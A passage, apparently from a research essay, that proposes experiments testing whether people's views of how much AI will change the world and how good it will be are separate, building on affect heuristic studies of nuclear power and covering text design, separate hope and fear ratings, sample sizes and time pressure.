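A direct test of whether the two views are psychologically separate would change how powerful people think AI will be, then measure whether they become more hopeful or more afraid. Among the affect heuristic experiments, the text about the high benefits of nuclear power came closest to this. Its claim that nuclear power could supply almost unlimited electricity makes the technology sound more important. In both the original experiment and the replication, readers of the high-benefit texts came to see the technologies as less risky. But the nuclear power text also described the electricity as good for the country's prosperity, so it changed readers' views of how much nuclear power matters and how good it is at the same time.

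An experiment on AI would need texts that differ only in what AI can do. One might describe AI that can do an hour of a skilled person's work without help, and another AI that can do a year of it. Neither could mention cures, weapons or lost jobs. Most examples of impressive work sound either helpful or threatening, so researchers should first check that readers find the texts equally pleasant. They should also check that the texts change how much readers expect AI to do, since Field's four texts hardly changed anyone's opinions.

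Researchers should then ask about hope and fear separately. Suppose a reader's hope rises from 5 to 7 and her fear from 4 to 6. She thinks more is at stake, but her hope still exceeds her fear by one point, so in this respect her view of how much AI will change things is separate from her view of how good it will be. If her hope rises to 7 while her fear stays at 4, the first view has affected the second.

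If people rely on the affect heuristic, the result could depend on how they already feel about AI. Someone who likes AI might take its greater power as good news and become less afraid, while someone who dislikes it might become less hopeful. These changes could cancel out in the average, so researchers would need to measure people's attitudes beforehand and analyze the two groups separately. To have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), they would need about 400 people per text, and more to compare people who like AI with people who don't.

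Researchers should also test whether people's views on how good AI will be affect their views on how much it will change. They could describe the same AI to everyone, tell some readers that a hospital owns it and others that a dictator does, and ask how much it will change the world. If readers expect the dictator's AI to change more, their view of how good it will be has affected their view of how much it will change. But that could be reasonable, because a dictator may have more power to use it, so a better comparison would be between a kind government and a cruel one with equal power.

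Future studies could also give some participants only a few seconds to answer and others several minutes. If ratings of how much AI will change things and how good it will be are linked only when people hurry, the two judgments may be separate for a forecaster but not for someone answering a poll quickly.
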